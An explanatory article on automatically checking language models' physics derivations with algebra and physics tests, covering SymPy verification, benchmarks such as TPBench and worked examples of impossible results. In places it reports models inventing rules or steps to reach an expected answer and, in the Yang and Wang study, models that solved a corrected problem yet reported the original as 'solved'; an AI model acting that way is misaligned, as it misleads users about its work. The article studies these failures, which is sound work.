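# Catching physically impossible answers from language models: checking the algebra and the physics separately

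## How an answer can be mathematically valid and physically impossible

Language models such as GPT and Claude can carry out long physics derivations, in which they choose an equation, rearrange it, and report a formula or a number. Researchers have built software that automatically decides whether to accept the result. This software can test whether the mathematics follows from its starting point, and whether any physical system could behave as the result describes. An answer can pass either test and fail the other, as a school problem shows.

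Someone throws a ball straight up at 15 m/s from a height of 20 m. With gravity at g = 10 m/s² and no air resistance, the height after t seconds is 20 + 15t − 5t². The ball lands when that height reaches zero. Dividing by −5 gives t² − 3t − 4 = 0, which factors into (t − 4)(t + 1) = 0, so the roots are 4 s and −1 s. A model asked when the ball lands might give any of the following four answers.

| Proposed landing time | Value of t² − 3t − 4 | Solves the equation? | Possible as a landing time? |
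|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0 | yes | yes |
| −1 s | 0 | yes | no |
| 3 s | −4 | no | yes |
| −2 s | 6 | no | no |

The answer −1 s is mathematically valid but physically impossible, because the ball leaves the hand at t = 0 and cannot land before that. The root does have a meaning, since the same quadratic describes a ball that left the ground at 25 m/s at t = −1 s and passes the 20 m mark at t = 0, still rising at 15 m/s. In a similar case from Virginia Highlands Community College course notes, an object falls 27 m after starting downward at 4 m/s. The roots are 1.97 s and −2.79 s, and the notes identify the negative one as a time before the motion under analysis begins. Both roots satisfy the quadratic, so only the wording of the problem rules out the negative one.

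The answer 3 s, by contrast, is physically possible but mathematically wrong. At t = 3 the height is 20 + 45 − 45 = 20 m, so the ball is only back level with the hand. A model could get 3 s by dropping the −4 and solving t² − 3t = 0, which gives the correct landing time for a ball thrown at the same speed from the ground. It could get −2 s by dropping the −3t instead, solving t² = 4, and picking the negative root.

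An *algebra check* is an automated test of whether each step, or the final expression, follows mathematically from the assumptions. For the ball, it can be as simple as substituting the proposed time into the quadratic. A *physics check* is an automated test of whether a result respects a physical law or bound, regardless of how it was derived. One example is the rule that a landing time must be positive. This rule can be applied to the result alone, but it is a weak test because both 3 s and 3,000 s pass.

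Either check can fail in two ways. A *miss* is a wrong answer that the check accepts, as the positive-time rule accepts 3 s. A *false alarm* is a correct answer that the check rejects. For example, if the question were when a ball would have to leave the ground to pass the hand at 15 m/s, −1 s would be correct, but the positive-time rule would reject it. The rule is valid only for landing times. The conditions under which a physics check is valid are its *scope*, and many false alarms come from using a rule outside its scope.

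Many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, compare the model's answer with a *reference answer*, the one the benchmark treats as correct, instead of checking the algebra or the physics. For the ball, the reference answer would be 4 s. This method depends on someone having already solved the problem correctly.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses *hallucination* for plausible falsehoods, which it treats as a special case of the errors a model can make. In its opening example, an open-source model was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and gave three different wrong dates. No calculation could have shown that those dates were wrong, because a birthday can't be derived from other facts about a person. But known laws limit what a derived result in physics can be, so physics checking deals with a narrower kind of hallucination, a fluent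 derivation that ends in a result no physical system could show. A reader can't tell from the fluency that the result is impossible. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) makes this point about engineering design, where a model gives invalid answers as confidently as valid ones, and argues that a check outside the model's control must determine whether an answer is valid.

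### The quantum mechanics needed for the checks

Many physics checks concern quantum mechanics, where everyday experience doesn't help much in spotting an impossible result. Readers need only a few terms to follow these checks.

A *wavefunction* ψ(x) describes the state of a particle by assigning a complex number to every position x. Its squared magnitude, |ψ(x)|², is a probability density. Integrating it over an interval gives the probability of finding the particle there. The integral over the whole line must equal 1 because the particle has to be somewhere. The University of Central Florida's *Quantum Mechanics* calls this the normalization condition.

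*Normalization* also means rescaling a function so that it satisfies the condition. Utah State University's *Wave Mechanics* says to compute C = ∫|φ(x)|² dx for the candidate function φ and, if C is finite, divide φ by √C. In one of its exercises, φ(x) = e^(−x²) and C is √(π/2), or about 1.25. If a model gave e^(−x²) as its final wavefunction, the total probability of finding the particle somewhere would be 125%. Dividing the function by √C, about 1.12, brings the total to 100%. A nonzero function that stays constant along the whole line has an infinite C, so it can't be normalized. In a *bound state*, the particle stays confined to a region, and C is always finite.

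An *operator* is a rule that turns one wavefunction into another. The *Hamiltonian*, H, is the operator for the total energy of a system. It appears in the Schrödinger equation, which determines the wavefunction at all later times from its initial form. Griffiths's *Introduction to Quantum Mechanics* compares this to the way Newton's law determines a classical path. The Hamiltonian also determines the *energy levels* of a bound system. These are the values E for which Hψ = Eψ has a solution that can serve as a wavefunction, and they are the only values a measurement of the energy can return.

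When a system has two basic states, its wavefunction is a pair of numbers and H is a two-by-two matrix. H must be *Hermitian*, which means that swapping its rows and columns and reversing the sign of every imaginary part gives back the same matrix. A Hermitian matrix has only real energy levels. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) has levels +1 and −1. If a sign error in the derivation changes the rows to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the levels become i and −i, which are physically impossible because a measured energy is always real.

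A *unitary* operator leaves the total probability unchanged whatever state it acts on. The evolution of a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, must be unitary, a requirement called *unitarity*. For example, the state (0.6, 0.8) has probabilities 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1. An operator that swaps the entries gives (0.8, 0.6), and the total is still 1. An operator that adds the second entry to the first gives (1.4, 0.8), whose "probabilities" of 1.96 and 0.64 add up to 2.6, so it cannot describe how a closed system evolves.

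The last term is the *standard deviation* σ of a measured quantity, which measures how widely results scatter when a measurement is repeated on many identically prepared copies of a system. Its square is the average of the squared results minus the square of the average result. If a position measurement gives 0 m half the time and 2 m half the time, the average is 1 m, the average square is 2 m², and σ is √(2 − 1) = 1 m. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the standard deviations of position and momentum cannot both be arbitrarily small. This is because the position operator x̂ and the momentum operator p̂ do not *commute*, meaning that their order matters. The difference x̂p̂ − p̂x̂ would be zero for ordinary numbers, but for these operators it equals iħ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant.

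### What the algebra leaves untested

Physics problems usually state fewer of their premises than problems in pure mathematics do, so the solver has to supply many of them. Before starting the algebra, the solver decides which law applies, what happens at the boundaries, and which effects are small enough to ignore. An algebra check takes these decisions as given. *Mathematical modelling in Physics (2025)* makes the general point that a model can be "internally valid and mathematically non-contradictory" and still lack relevance to reality.

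In the ball example above, the answer of 3 s came from a lost term, which an algebra check catches by comparing one line with the next. But a model could also misread the problem and start from a height of zero. Its first line would then be 15t − 5t² = 0, every later step would follow correctly, and the answer would again be 3 s. The algebra check would accept every step, and the physics check would accept the answer because the time is positive. Both would miss the error because the equation describes a different ball from the one in the problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, call an unstated change of premises like this modeling drift.

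Approximations raise the same problem. The standard treatment of a pendulum replaces sin θ with θ, measured in radians. At 5 degrees the replacement is off by about 0.1%. At 90 degrees it gives 1.57 instead of 1. The algebra after the replacement is identical in both cases, so checking the later steps can't show whether the approximation was justified. A checker would need to know the angle and compare it with the range in which the approximation holds.

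Sometimes the fault is in the problem itself. OpenStax's *Problem solving basics for one dimensional kinematics*, a section of a free textbook, describes a runner who accelerates at 0.40 m/s² for 100 s, which gives a final speed of 40 m/s, or roughly 150 km/h. The formula and arithmetic are correct, but nobody can keep up that acceleration on foot for 100 seconds. The textbook teaches students to treat such an answer as a sign that a premise is unreasonable or that some premises conflict. An automated physics check with a limit on human running speed would also flag the answer, but it would not show by itself whether the model or the question was at fault.

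### Derivations with missing premises

In *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions*, Meadows, James and Freitas (2024) tried to elicit derivations that were "algebraically coherent, yet unphysical" by withholding part of the physics. They took 60 derivations from Wikipedia, rewrote them so that each line performed roughly one operation, and split them into 218 shorter ones at about graduate level, covering electromagnetism, quantum mechanics, and classical and statistical mechanics. Each prompt gave some premises and a goal equation, and the model had to write the equations in between.

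A toy example from the paper shows how removing a premise changes the task. Given q(a) = eᵃ and G(a) = −eᵃ + dq/da, the model must derive e^G(a) = 1. The derivative of eᵃ is eᵃ, so G(a) = 0 and e^G(a) = 1. Without the second premise, the prompt doesn't define G, so the model has to recall or reconstruct the definition, or derive the result another way. In the actual test, the researchers used derivations with at least three premises and removed none, one or two of them.

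Meadows and colleagues then assessed 300 derivations by hand. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the work began, was correct in 83% of cases with all premises present, 73% with one removed and 57% with two removed. These figures are generous because the graders looked mainly at the mathematics, allowed one or two missing steps, and were lenient where a derivation neglected the underlying physics. They expected professional physicists to give lower marks, particularly when two premises were missing.

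Hand grading mattered because the automatic scores of the time measured symbol-by-symbol overlap with a reference derivation. One GPT-4 derivation scored 81 out of 100 on such a measure, close to the model's average of 84, even though its value for an integral was wrong by a factor of 2π.

Three excerpts from GPT-4's output show mathematics in conflict with known physics, and Meadows and colleagues print the equations.

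The clearest example comes from quantum mechanics and involves the operator a†a, which counts the quanta of energy in an oscillator. GPT-4 wrote an expression for a†a containing −x̂p̂ + p̂x̂, then a second expression that was identical except that it contained +x̂p̂ − p̂x̂. An algebra check that treats x̂ and p̂ as ordinary numbers would accept this step, because these terms would cancel in both expressions. But x̂ and p̂ are the position and momentum operators, and x̂p̂ − p̂x̂ equals iħ. With the prefactors included, the two expressions differ by exactly 1, which is one quantum of energy. Treating them as equal assumes that position and momentum commute, which contradicts the uncertainty principle.

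In the optics excerpt, GPT-4 was deriving Snell's law, n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂, which relates the angles of a light ray on either side of a boundary between two materials. A material's refractive index n is the speed of light in vacuum, c, divided by the speed of light in the material. GPT-4's last line states the law correctly, but an earlier step sets c sin θ₁, n₁ sin θ₁, c sin θ₂ and n₂ sin θ₂ all equal. This makes the two angles the same, so the light does not bend. It also makes each index equal to c, about 300 million when c is in metres per second, so light would travel at 1 m/s in both materials.

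The electromagnetism excerpt also ends in a correct law. Under Gauss's law, the divergence of the electric field at each point is proportional to the charge density there. GPT-4 started from the version that integrates both sides over a volume, divided both sides by the volume, and concluded that the point-by-point version followed. But dividing by the volume gives only averages, and two quantities can have the same average without matching anywhere. For example, 1 and 3 have the same average as 2 and 2. Meadows and colleagues describe the error as assuming that the field and charge density are constant throughout space, which would make the step valid. One could equally call it a mathematical mistake, so the two kinds of failure are not always clearly distinct.

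The optics and electromagnetism excerpts both end in true laws, so a check of only the final line would accept them, whether it tested the algebra or the physics. The impossible claims are in intermediate lines, so a physics check can catch them only if it covers those lines too, for example by testing whether a refractive index of 300 million is credible.

Meadows and colleagues suggest that this pattern arose because GPT-4 often worked backward from the goal equation and filled in whatever lines would connect it to the premises. One prompt gave σ² as an integral and asked for a derivation of σ² = ⟨g|g⟩. In quantum mechanics notation, ⟨g| and |g⟩ are two forms of the same vector, so choosing one fixes the other. GPT-4 set ⟨g| equal to the whole integral and |g⟩ equal to 1. Their product gives the required line, but the choices make no sense as vectors. Similarly, in the derivation with the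 stray 2π, the factor appears in the second-to-last line but is missing from the last, which is the goal equation.

The researchers call working backward "perhaps the core mechanism" behind such derivations. They inferred this from reading outputs, and the task encouraged working backward because every prompt displayed the goal. A model that has to find an unknown answer has no such target, although known results can also serve as targets. Under the grading instructions in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), a response is unfaithful if it changes a sign or factor without justification to match a known result.

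Meadows and colleagues doubted that connecting a language model to symbolic mathematics software would solve the problem on its own. Such software can carry out a manipulation without error, but whether the manipulation is allowed depends on the physics, which was implicit in these derivations. They suggested that models also consult a physics knowledge base while they reason, in addition to using the software.

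### The case for a separate physical test

In the position paper *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (first version June 2025), Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that methods for getting models to correct themselves must evaluate physical plausibility as well as logical consistency. They say a model's output should conserve energy, momentum and charge, have matching units, respect the symmetries of the Hamiltonian, and meet conditions specific to the problem, such as a wavefunction vanishing at the walls of a box.

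One example in the position paper is a small quantum system in contact with a large environment, or bath. A model might place the system's particles and the bath's particles on the same sites of a lattice. The equations would look normal, but the system and the bath are supposed to be separate. The paper argues from examples like this one and does not measure how often such errors occur. It also makes the stronger claim that prompting alone cannot solve the problem and that physics needs specially trained models with their own verification tools.

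The models that Meadows and colleagues tested have long been superseded. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit 308 apparent errors on physics benchmarks, and the physicists attributed only 19 to the model. Impossible premises remain a separate difficulty. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each altered in one place to make the situation it described impossible. In one family of problems, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. The calculated displacement of the beam's left end is 3.49 mm upward, but the altered problem includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. Three models, including GPT-6-Astra, rejected all 30 altered problems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two.

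Three recent Claude models sometimes failed in a way that GPT-4's derivations did not show. They let an impossible problem through in 12 of 90 attempts, even though all 12 replies mentioned the flaw. In 11 of those replies, the model solved a corrected version of the problem but still reported the original as "solved". Software that reads only the status would pass the answer on.

Changing the prompt helped somewhat, which is relevant to the claim by Lu and colleagues. When Yang and Wang let four models label a problem "flawed" and asked them to name the defect, three rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. Asking only about feasibility worked better. In a companion study, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), they set loads and speeds just above or below the point of collapse. Claude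 Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible new design when asked only whether it was feasible, and they rejected no feasible ones. They had accepted some of the same impossible designs as "solved" when the prompt asked for a full answer.

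## Translating a derivation into code and checking its algebra

A model's derivation mixes formulas with sentences, and no program can test it in that form. Most algebra checks first translate it into code for a *computer algebra system*, software such as SymPy that manipulates formulas exactly instead of only computing numbers. The translation involves several decisions, and a mistake in any of them can make the check accept a wrong step or reject a correct one.

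### From a written line to a test

Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, tested models on 57 problems that range from undergraduate exercises to steps in research papers. In one solution, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote

∇²E = iω(σ − iω)E = ω(σ + iω)E,

where E is an electric field, ω a frequency and σ a conductivity.

The program first has to extract the claims, and this line contains two. The first equality is supposed to follow from Maxwell's equations, so testing it would require those equations as premises. The second claim is that iω(σ − iω) equals ω(σ + iω), which a program can test without any physics. Elsewhere an equals sign may introduce a definition, which needs no test, or an approximation, which an exact test would reject.

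The program then declares what kind of object each symbol is. Here ω and σ are positive real numbers. In other problems a symbol may be an integer, such as the number of an energy level, or an operator, such as x̂ or p̂ in GPT-4's faulty a†a step. The program must also declare that the order of operators matters.

Parsing turns the written formula into objects that the software can calculate with, and ambiguous notation can cause errors at this step. SymPy's standard text parser reads a capital I as the imaginary unit and a capital E as Euler's number, about 2.718. Unless the program declares I as an ordinary symbol, the parser therefore turns I²R, the power that a current I dissipates in a resistance R, into −R.

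To test the step, the program subtracts one side from the other. For GPT-4o's line, the difference is (1 − i)ω(ω − σ), which is not zero in general, so the step is wrong. With ω = 2 and σ = 1, for example, the left side is 4 + 2i and the right side is 2 + 4i. Chung and colleagues attribute the error to a dropped factor of i, and they often saw models drop factors of i, minus signs and constants.

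Finally, the program tests the last line, usually against a reference answer. The last line can be correct even when earlier steps are wrong, as in GPT-4's derivation of Snell's law. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* used a model judge to read the reasoning behind 39 models' correct answers on its quantum field theory benchmark. The judge found that the reasoning failed to support the answer in 7.2% of cases on average. For example, Llama 4 Maverick derived 28h² + 8h for one entry of a matrix, then used 4h(2h + 1) for the same entry. At h = 1, these expressions equal 36 and 12. The second expression was correct, so the final answer matched the reference.

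### Answer formats that a program can run

Many benchmarks avoid some of the parsing trouble by requiring the final answer as code. Each TPBench problem specifies a Python function with named inputs, and the model has to fill it in. The grading program runs the model's function and an expert's function on the same inputs and compares the outputs. An answer written in a different form from the expert's still passes if it gives the same numbers.

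One of the undergraduate problems asks for the frequency of a photon after it scatters off an electron at rest. If the photon arrives with energy E and leaves at an angle θ, its new energy is

1 / [1/E + (1 − cos θ)/mc²],

where mc² is the electron's rest energy, 511 keV. Suppose the photon also arrives with 511 keV. At 60 degrees the correct function gives 341 keV. A function with a minus sign in place of the plus gives 1,022 keV, so the test rejects it. At zero degrees, however, both functions give 511 keV, and a grader that used only this input would accept the wrong one.

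Chung and colleagues considered other formats, but multiple-choice questions would make guessing easier, and numerical test cases in the prompt would lengthen it and force the model to do decimal arithmetic. They also tried GPT-4o as a judge, but nearly 20% of the solutions it gave the top grade failed the numerical test, often because it had not recognized that two complicated expressions were different.

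*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the same format to produce thousands of training problems. Its grader usually runs five inputs, and the two functions must agree to within 10⁻⁶ on each. It uses one input when the answer has no parameters and up to ten for the hardest problems. The grader stops any function that takes longer than 10 seconds. In 140,058 graded attempts, the grader or the reference code failed 91 times (0.065%). This figure excludes correct derivations that a model turned into faulty code, which the grader marks wrong.

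The format works only if every correct solution gives the same number. For example, physicists use two opposite sign conventions for distances in spacetime. Switching between them can flip the sign of an answer, so each problem has to state which one applies. Woodward and colleagues found that some of these statements gave away too much of the method. After they corrected the problems, validation scores fell from about 60 to 54.

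Requiring a function that returns numbers also limits which problems a benchmark can include. TPBench leaves out problems whose final answer contains a tensor, a derivative, an integral or a curved spacetime, because such answers have many equivalent forms. For instance, the formula for the spacetime around a black hole depends on the coordinate system. Woodward and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking only for the constants in a longer expression that the model has to derive. They also ask for ratios, categories and yes/no answers. They report no case of a model guessing, but a correct yes or no is much weaker evidence than five matching numbers, because a guess would be right half the time.

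The October 2026 benchmark in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics* keeps each answer as a formula. SymPy compares it with the reference answer, and if the comparison fails or is inconclusive, Claude Opus 5 judges whether the two are equivalent, with a worked solution to refer to. Of GPT-6.1-Sol's 75 answers, 51 passed the symbolic comparison and the judge accepted the other 24, for a perfect score. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, 64 passed and the judge accepted 10 more. Gemini was therefore 13 problems ahead on the symbolic comparison alone, but one behind in the final score. The symbolic score doesn't reliably show which model is better, because it also depends on the form in which a model writes a correct answer. The final score, however, depends on a language model's judgment for almost a third of GPT-6.1-Sol's answers.

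### Deciding whether two formulas are equal

Two formulas are equal when their difference is zero. A computer algebra system expands the difference, cancels terms, and applies identities such as sin²x + cos²x = 1. This can always determine whether two polynomials with ordinary number coefficients are equal, because expanding and collecting terms leaves zero exactly when they are.

With other formulas, the software may fail to simplify the difference between two equal expressions to zero. For example, √(3 + 2√2) equals 1 + √2, as squaring 1 + √2 shows. Software without a rule for nested roots leaves √(3 + 2√2) − (1 + √2) unsimplified, and a program that treats every remainder as an error would reject this correct step.

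Better software can reduce this problem but cannot eliminate it. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every formula in a certain class, whether the formula is zero for all values of its variable x. The class consists of formulas built from rational numbers, π, the natural logarithm of 2 and x, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine, the exponential function and the absolute value, all of which may be nested.

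The proof converts an equation in whole numbers into a formula G(x) that is negative for some x exactly when the equation has a solution. This is possible because sin(πx) is zero only when x is a whole number, so it can be used in a formula to distinguish whole numbers from all others. The formula |G(x)| − G(x) is then zero for all x exactly when the equation has no solution. An algorithm that recognized every formula equal to zero would therefore also decide which of these equations have solutions. Logicians had already proved that no algorithm can do that for all equations in which unknowns may appear as exponents.

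Most steps in a physics derivation are far simpler than the formulas in this proof, and software handles them easily. But a program still needs a third verdict, "undecided", for a remainder that it can neither reduce to zero nor show to be nonzero.

In such cases the program can evaluate both sides at random points. One clear disagreement shows that the formulas differ. Agreement doesn't prove that they are equal, but for polynomials the *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* limits the chance of a false pass. Suppose the difference between the two sides is a polynomial of degree d that is not identically zero, and the program picks each variable independently and uniformly from N values. The chance that the difference is zero at the chosen point is at most d/N.

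GPT-4o's line with the misplaced i illustrates the bound. The difference, (1 − i)ω(ω − σ), has degree 2, and for positive values it is zero only when ω equals σ. If the program picks both values at random from the whole numbers 1 to 10, they are equal in 10 of the 100 possible pairs, so the wrong step passes 10% of the time, within the lemma's limit of 2/10, or 20%. With a million values to pick from, the chance falls to one in a million and the limit to two in a million.

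A nonzero polynomial of degree 20 in one variable has at most 20 roots, so an error can go undetected at no more than 20 of a million sample values. The probability of a false pass is at most 20/1,000,000, or 0.00002, per test. A second independent test lowers this limit to 0.0000000004. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives the same limits for several variables.

The lemma does not cover sines, exponentials or roots. For example, sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so a program that samples only whole numbers would accept the false claim that sin(πx) = 0 for all x, however many points it tried. Sampling fractions as well exposes the error. Testing such formulas at random points can give strong evidence that they are equal, but only a proof establishes that they are equal everywhere, so some researchers use proof assistants such as Lean instead.

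*SymPyBench* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 15,045 university-level physics questions. A language model wrote Python code for each problem, and the researchers kept the code only if it reproduced the known answer, which it did for about 88% of problems. For some questions the model also wrote the answer as a formula, and the researchers compared the formula with the code at about 20 random sets of inputs.

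Computers round decimal numbers, so a numerical test also needs a tolerance, and a badly chosen one hides errors. One of Imani and colleagues' problems asks for the lowest energy of an electron in a metal cube 2.37 cm wide, which is about 3 × 10⁻³⁴ joules. With a fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁶ joules, the test would accept zero, or an answer a billion billion times too large. A tolerance relative to the size of the answer avoids this. A poor choice of inputs can also hide errors. At an angle of 0.01 radians, sin θ and θ differ by less than 0.0000002, so a test with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would not detect that a derivation had replaced sin θ with θ.

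### Declaring what the symbols can be

The rule √(x²) = x holds for positive x but not for negative x. At x = −3, the left side is √9, or 3. SymPy therefore simplifies √(x²) to x if the program declares x positive, and to |x| if the program declares only that x is real. Without any declaration, SymPy leaves √(x²) unchanged because x might be complex.

A wrong declaration about a variable can cause a program to accept an impossible result. Suppose a ball hits a wall at 3 m/s and bounces straight back without losing energy. Conservation of energy gives v² = 9 for the velocity after the bounce, and the correct answer is −3 m/s because the ball has reversed direction. If the program declares v positive, it will accept the step v = √(v²) = 3, which would mean the ball passed through the wall.

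The opposite mistake, leaving out a valid assumption, causes a false alarm. A mass m is positive, so √(m²) = m is a correct step, but a program cannot simplify √(m²) − m to zero unless m is declared positive. Integer variables must also be declared. The energy levels of a particle in a box follow from sin(nπ) = 0, which is true for every integer n but false for n = 0.5, where the sine is 1.

Random test inputs have to be physically possible. Imani and colleagues vary the numbers in their problems at random, and one of their printed examples asks for the electric field of a nucleus with 1.3 protons. Woodward and colleagues first sampled inputs at random and often got values that no physical system could have. A correct function may crash or behave strangely on such values, so they had the model that wrote each problem choose physically possible inputs. This prevents some false alarms, but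 a narrow range can hide errors. For example, if every test value of v is positive, a numerical test will accept √(v²) = v even when the problem allows v to be negative.

### Invented rules and wrong starting points

Some of the errors in TPBench are rules that a model made up to reach a result it already expected. One involves γ5, a matrix from the theory of particles such as the electron. Its square is the identity matrix, written 1, so

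(1 + γ5)(1 − γ5) = 1 − γ5² = 0.

OpenAI's o1 had to calculate the trace of a product of matrices, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The product contained (1 + γ5)(1 − γ5). The model noted that this was zero, which makes the whole trace zero. It then wrote that the γ5 matrices had to be "kept separate" to avoid this, and that it should expand the trace without combining the two factors.

No such rule exists, and an algebra check can show this with explicit matrices. In a suitable basis, 1 + γ5 is diagonal with entries 0, 0, 2, 2, and 1 − γ5 is diagonal with entries 2, 2, 0, 0, so their product is zero. Expanding the product gives 1 − γ5 + γ5 − γ5², which is also zero. The program rejects o1's next line if it contains a nonzero trace.

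The check works only if the program declares γ5 correctly. If it treats γ5 as an ordinary number, 1 − γ5² is generally not zero. At γ5 = 3, for example, it is −8. The program would then reject o1's true statement that the product is zero and might accept the false step that follows.

Chung and colleagues explain that o1 was working with incorrect expressions and guessed or recalled the correct solution. It reached that solution in only one of several attempts, and a comparison of final answers would have accepted that attempt.

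GPT-4o invented a rule of arithmetic in another problem, where it wrote

√(ωσ) ≈ √(ωσ)(1/√2 + i/√2).

With ω and σ both equal to 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is about 0.71 + 0.71i. The right side equals the square root of iωσ, so adding an i under the first root would make the line correct. According to Chung and colleagues, the derivation needed an imaginary part, and the model made up a step that supplied one.

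An algebra check still doesn't catch a wrong starting equation, like the one for the ball thrown from height zero. For example, GPT-4o recalled the wavefunctions of a quantum particle in a box with walls at x = −L/2 and x = L/2 as √(2/L) sin(nπx/L) for every whole number n. The wavefunction must be zero at the walls, but for n = 1 this sine has its greatest magnitude there. The correct function for n = 1 is √(2/L) cos(πx/L).

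The wrong function passes several reasonable tests. Its total probability in the box is 1, and it satisfies the energy equation there with the correct energy for n = 1. Suppose the model then uses the sine to calculate the average of x², which measures how far the particle tends to be from the center. Integrating correctly gives 0.134L², about four times the true value of 0.033L². Catching the error requires testing the wavefunction at the walls.

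TPBench also contains a case of modeling drift. Chung and colleagues asked for a contribution to a particle's magnetic moment and put an extra factor of 1/√2 into the interaction. The model used a published solution for the usual interaction and left out the factor. A program could catch this error only by comparing the model's starting formula with the one in the question.

### Checking whole derivations with SymPy

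Chung and colleagues first told models to check their own work by breaking each calculation into small steps and verifying every step in SymPy. This corrected a few mistakes in easy problems, but more often it disrupted the reasoning and made the results worse. In hard problems, the models struggled to identify steps that SymPy could check.

SymPy did help with a calculation that the researchers had already isolated. They asked o1 and o3-mini for the leading real term in the expansion of a complicated expression in a small quantity k. The models usually assumed this term was proportional to k², but the real k² terms cancel, so the leading one is proportional to k⁴. When prompted to write and run SymPy code, the models could produce code that gave the correct result.

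Several of the same researchers then moved the check to after the solution was complete. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write 50 solutions to each problem. Their program ran the final answers on five test inputs and kept one solution from each group whose answers gave the same numbers. A language model with access to SymPy then divided each remaining solution into numbered steps, wrote a script to redo each calculation, and compared the output with the result in the solution. Finally, it gave the solution a score of 0 or 1.

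The program repeated this process ten times for each solution and chose the solution with the highest average score. If several solutions were nearly tied, a language model compared them in pairs. The checker had no access to the reference answer, so the method can also choose among proposed solutions to unsolved problems.

Gao and colleagues used graduate and research problems from levels 3 to 5 of TPBench and 20 of the harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems. "Majority vote" means choosing the most common answer among the 50 solutions. The last column counts the problems with at least one correct solution among the 50.

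| Problems | Model | Average single attempt | Majority vote | SymPy check | Any of 50 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPBench level 3 (11) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| TPBench level 4 (14) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.8 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| TPBench level 4 (14) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| TPBench level 4 (14) | o4-mini-high | 7.4 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| TPBench level 5 (11) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
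| TPBench level 5 (11) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| TPBench level 5 (11) | o4-mini-high | 2.3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| AIME (20) | Gemini 2.0 | 2.3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| AIME (20) | Gemini 2.5 | 14.3 | 16 | 16 | 20 |

The most striking result was on the research problems, where the SymPy check raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 29.3% for an average attempt to 54.5%. With the check it solved six of the 11 problems, while majority vote solved four. Across TPBench, the SymPy check beat majority vote in four of the seven comparisons, tied in two and lost in one. With so few problems, differences of one or two could easily be due to chance. Gao and colleagues write that the two methods tied on AIME for both models, but their figures show a tie only for Gemini 2.5.

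Gao and colleagues also tested a simpler checker, in which the model read each solution and said whether it was correct, without using SymPy. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on level 3, this checker chose a correct solution for two of 11 problems, compared with nine for the SymPy checker. A single attempt solved 5.8 on average. But the SymPy checker also went through each solution step by step, and Gao and colleagues attribute the gains to both changes. They did not test step-by-step checking without SymPy, so it is unknown how much SymPy alone contributed.

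On the level 4 and 5 problems, the checker divided each solution into 8.2 steps on average and wrote a SymPy script for 83% of the steps. It rated 88% of the steps correct, so it flagged about one step per solution. It could handle ordinary algebra, derivatives and integrals, but not general tensor calculations or the path integrals of quantum field theory. It sometimes marked a solution down because it could not verify a correct step that used these methods.

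Gao and colleagues print two of the checker's reports in full. One concerns the distribution of galaxies' dark-matter halos. The solution involved integrating x times a bell curve with standard deviation σ, from a lower limit ν to infinity, and gave the result as σ²/√(2π) times an exponential. SymPy's result had σ in place of σ². The solution's value is twice the correct one when σ = 2, but the two agree when σ = 1, so a numerical test using σ = 1 would miss the error.

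The checker flagged a similar mistake in a second integral and gave the solution a score of 0. It passed the later steps that used the two wrong integrals because those steps followed correctly from them. This helps locate an error, but it also means that a passed step may contain a false formula.

The last step of the same report shows a weakness in the checker. The solution's final formula, as printed, contains erfc where the derivation leads to erf. The two functions add up to 1, and at an input of 1, erf is about 0.84 and erfc about 0.16. The SymPy script used erf throughout, yet the checker reported that its result matched the solution. The error came from a language model, which had compared SymPy's output with the written formula. The script would have exposed the mismatch if it had subtracted the written formula from its own result and evaluated the difference at a random point.

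The other report concerns the creation of particles in an expanding universe. The checker found that one formula lacked a factor in the denominator, but it passed the first eight steps of a solution that Gao and colleagues call "not very close" to the correct one. One of those steps solved an equation for the time, which could be complex, at which a frequency becomes zero. The algebra was correct, but the equation used a formula for the size of the universe that the solution had restricted to negative times. The time it found had a positive real part, so the equation should have used the formula for later times.

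The checker ran no calculation for this step. It wrote its reasoning in the script as comments, which Python ignores. In the step it did flag, the script took the integral's value as given instead of computing it. The number of steps with a SymPy script is therefore higher than the number SymPy verified.

### When a SymPy check lowers the score

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) reports a much less favorable result. Yin built a system in which a language model splits a mathematics problem into subproblems and solves them, SymPy verifies the results, and the model combines them into a final answer. In three runs on 20 problems, the system solved 16, 15 and 13. The same kind of model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, worked alone and solved all 20 each time.

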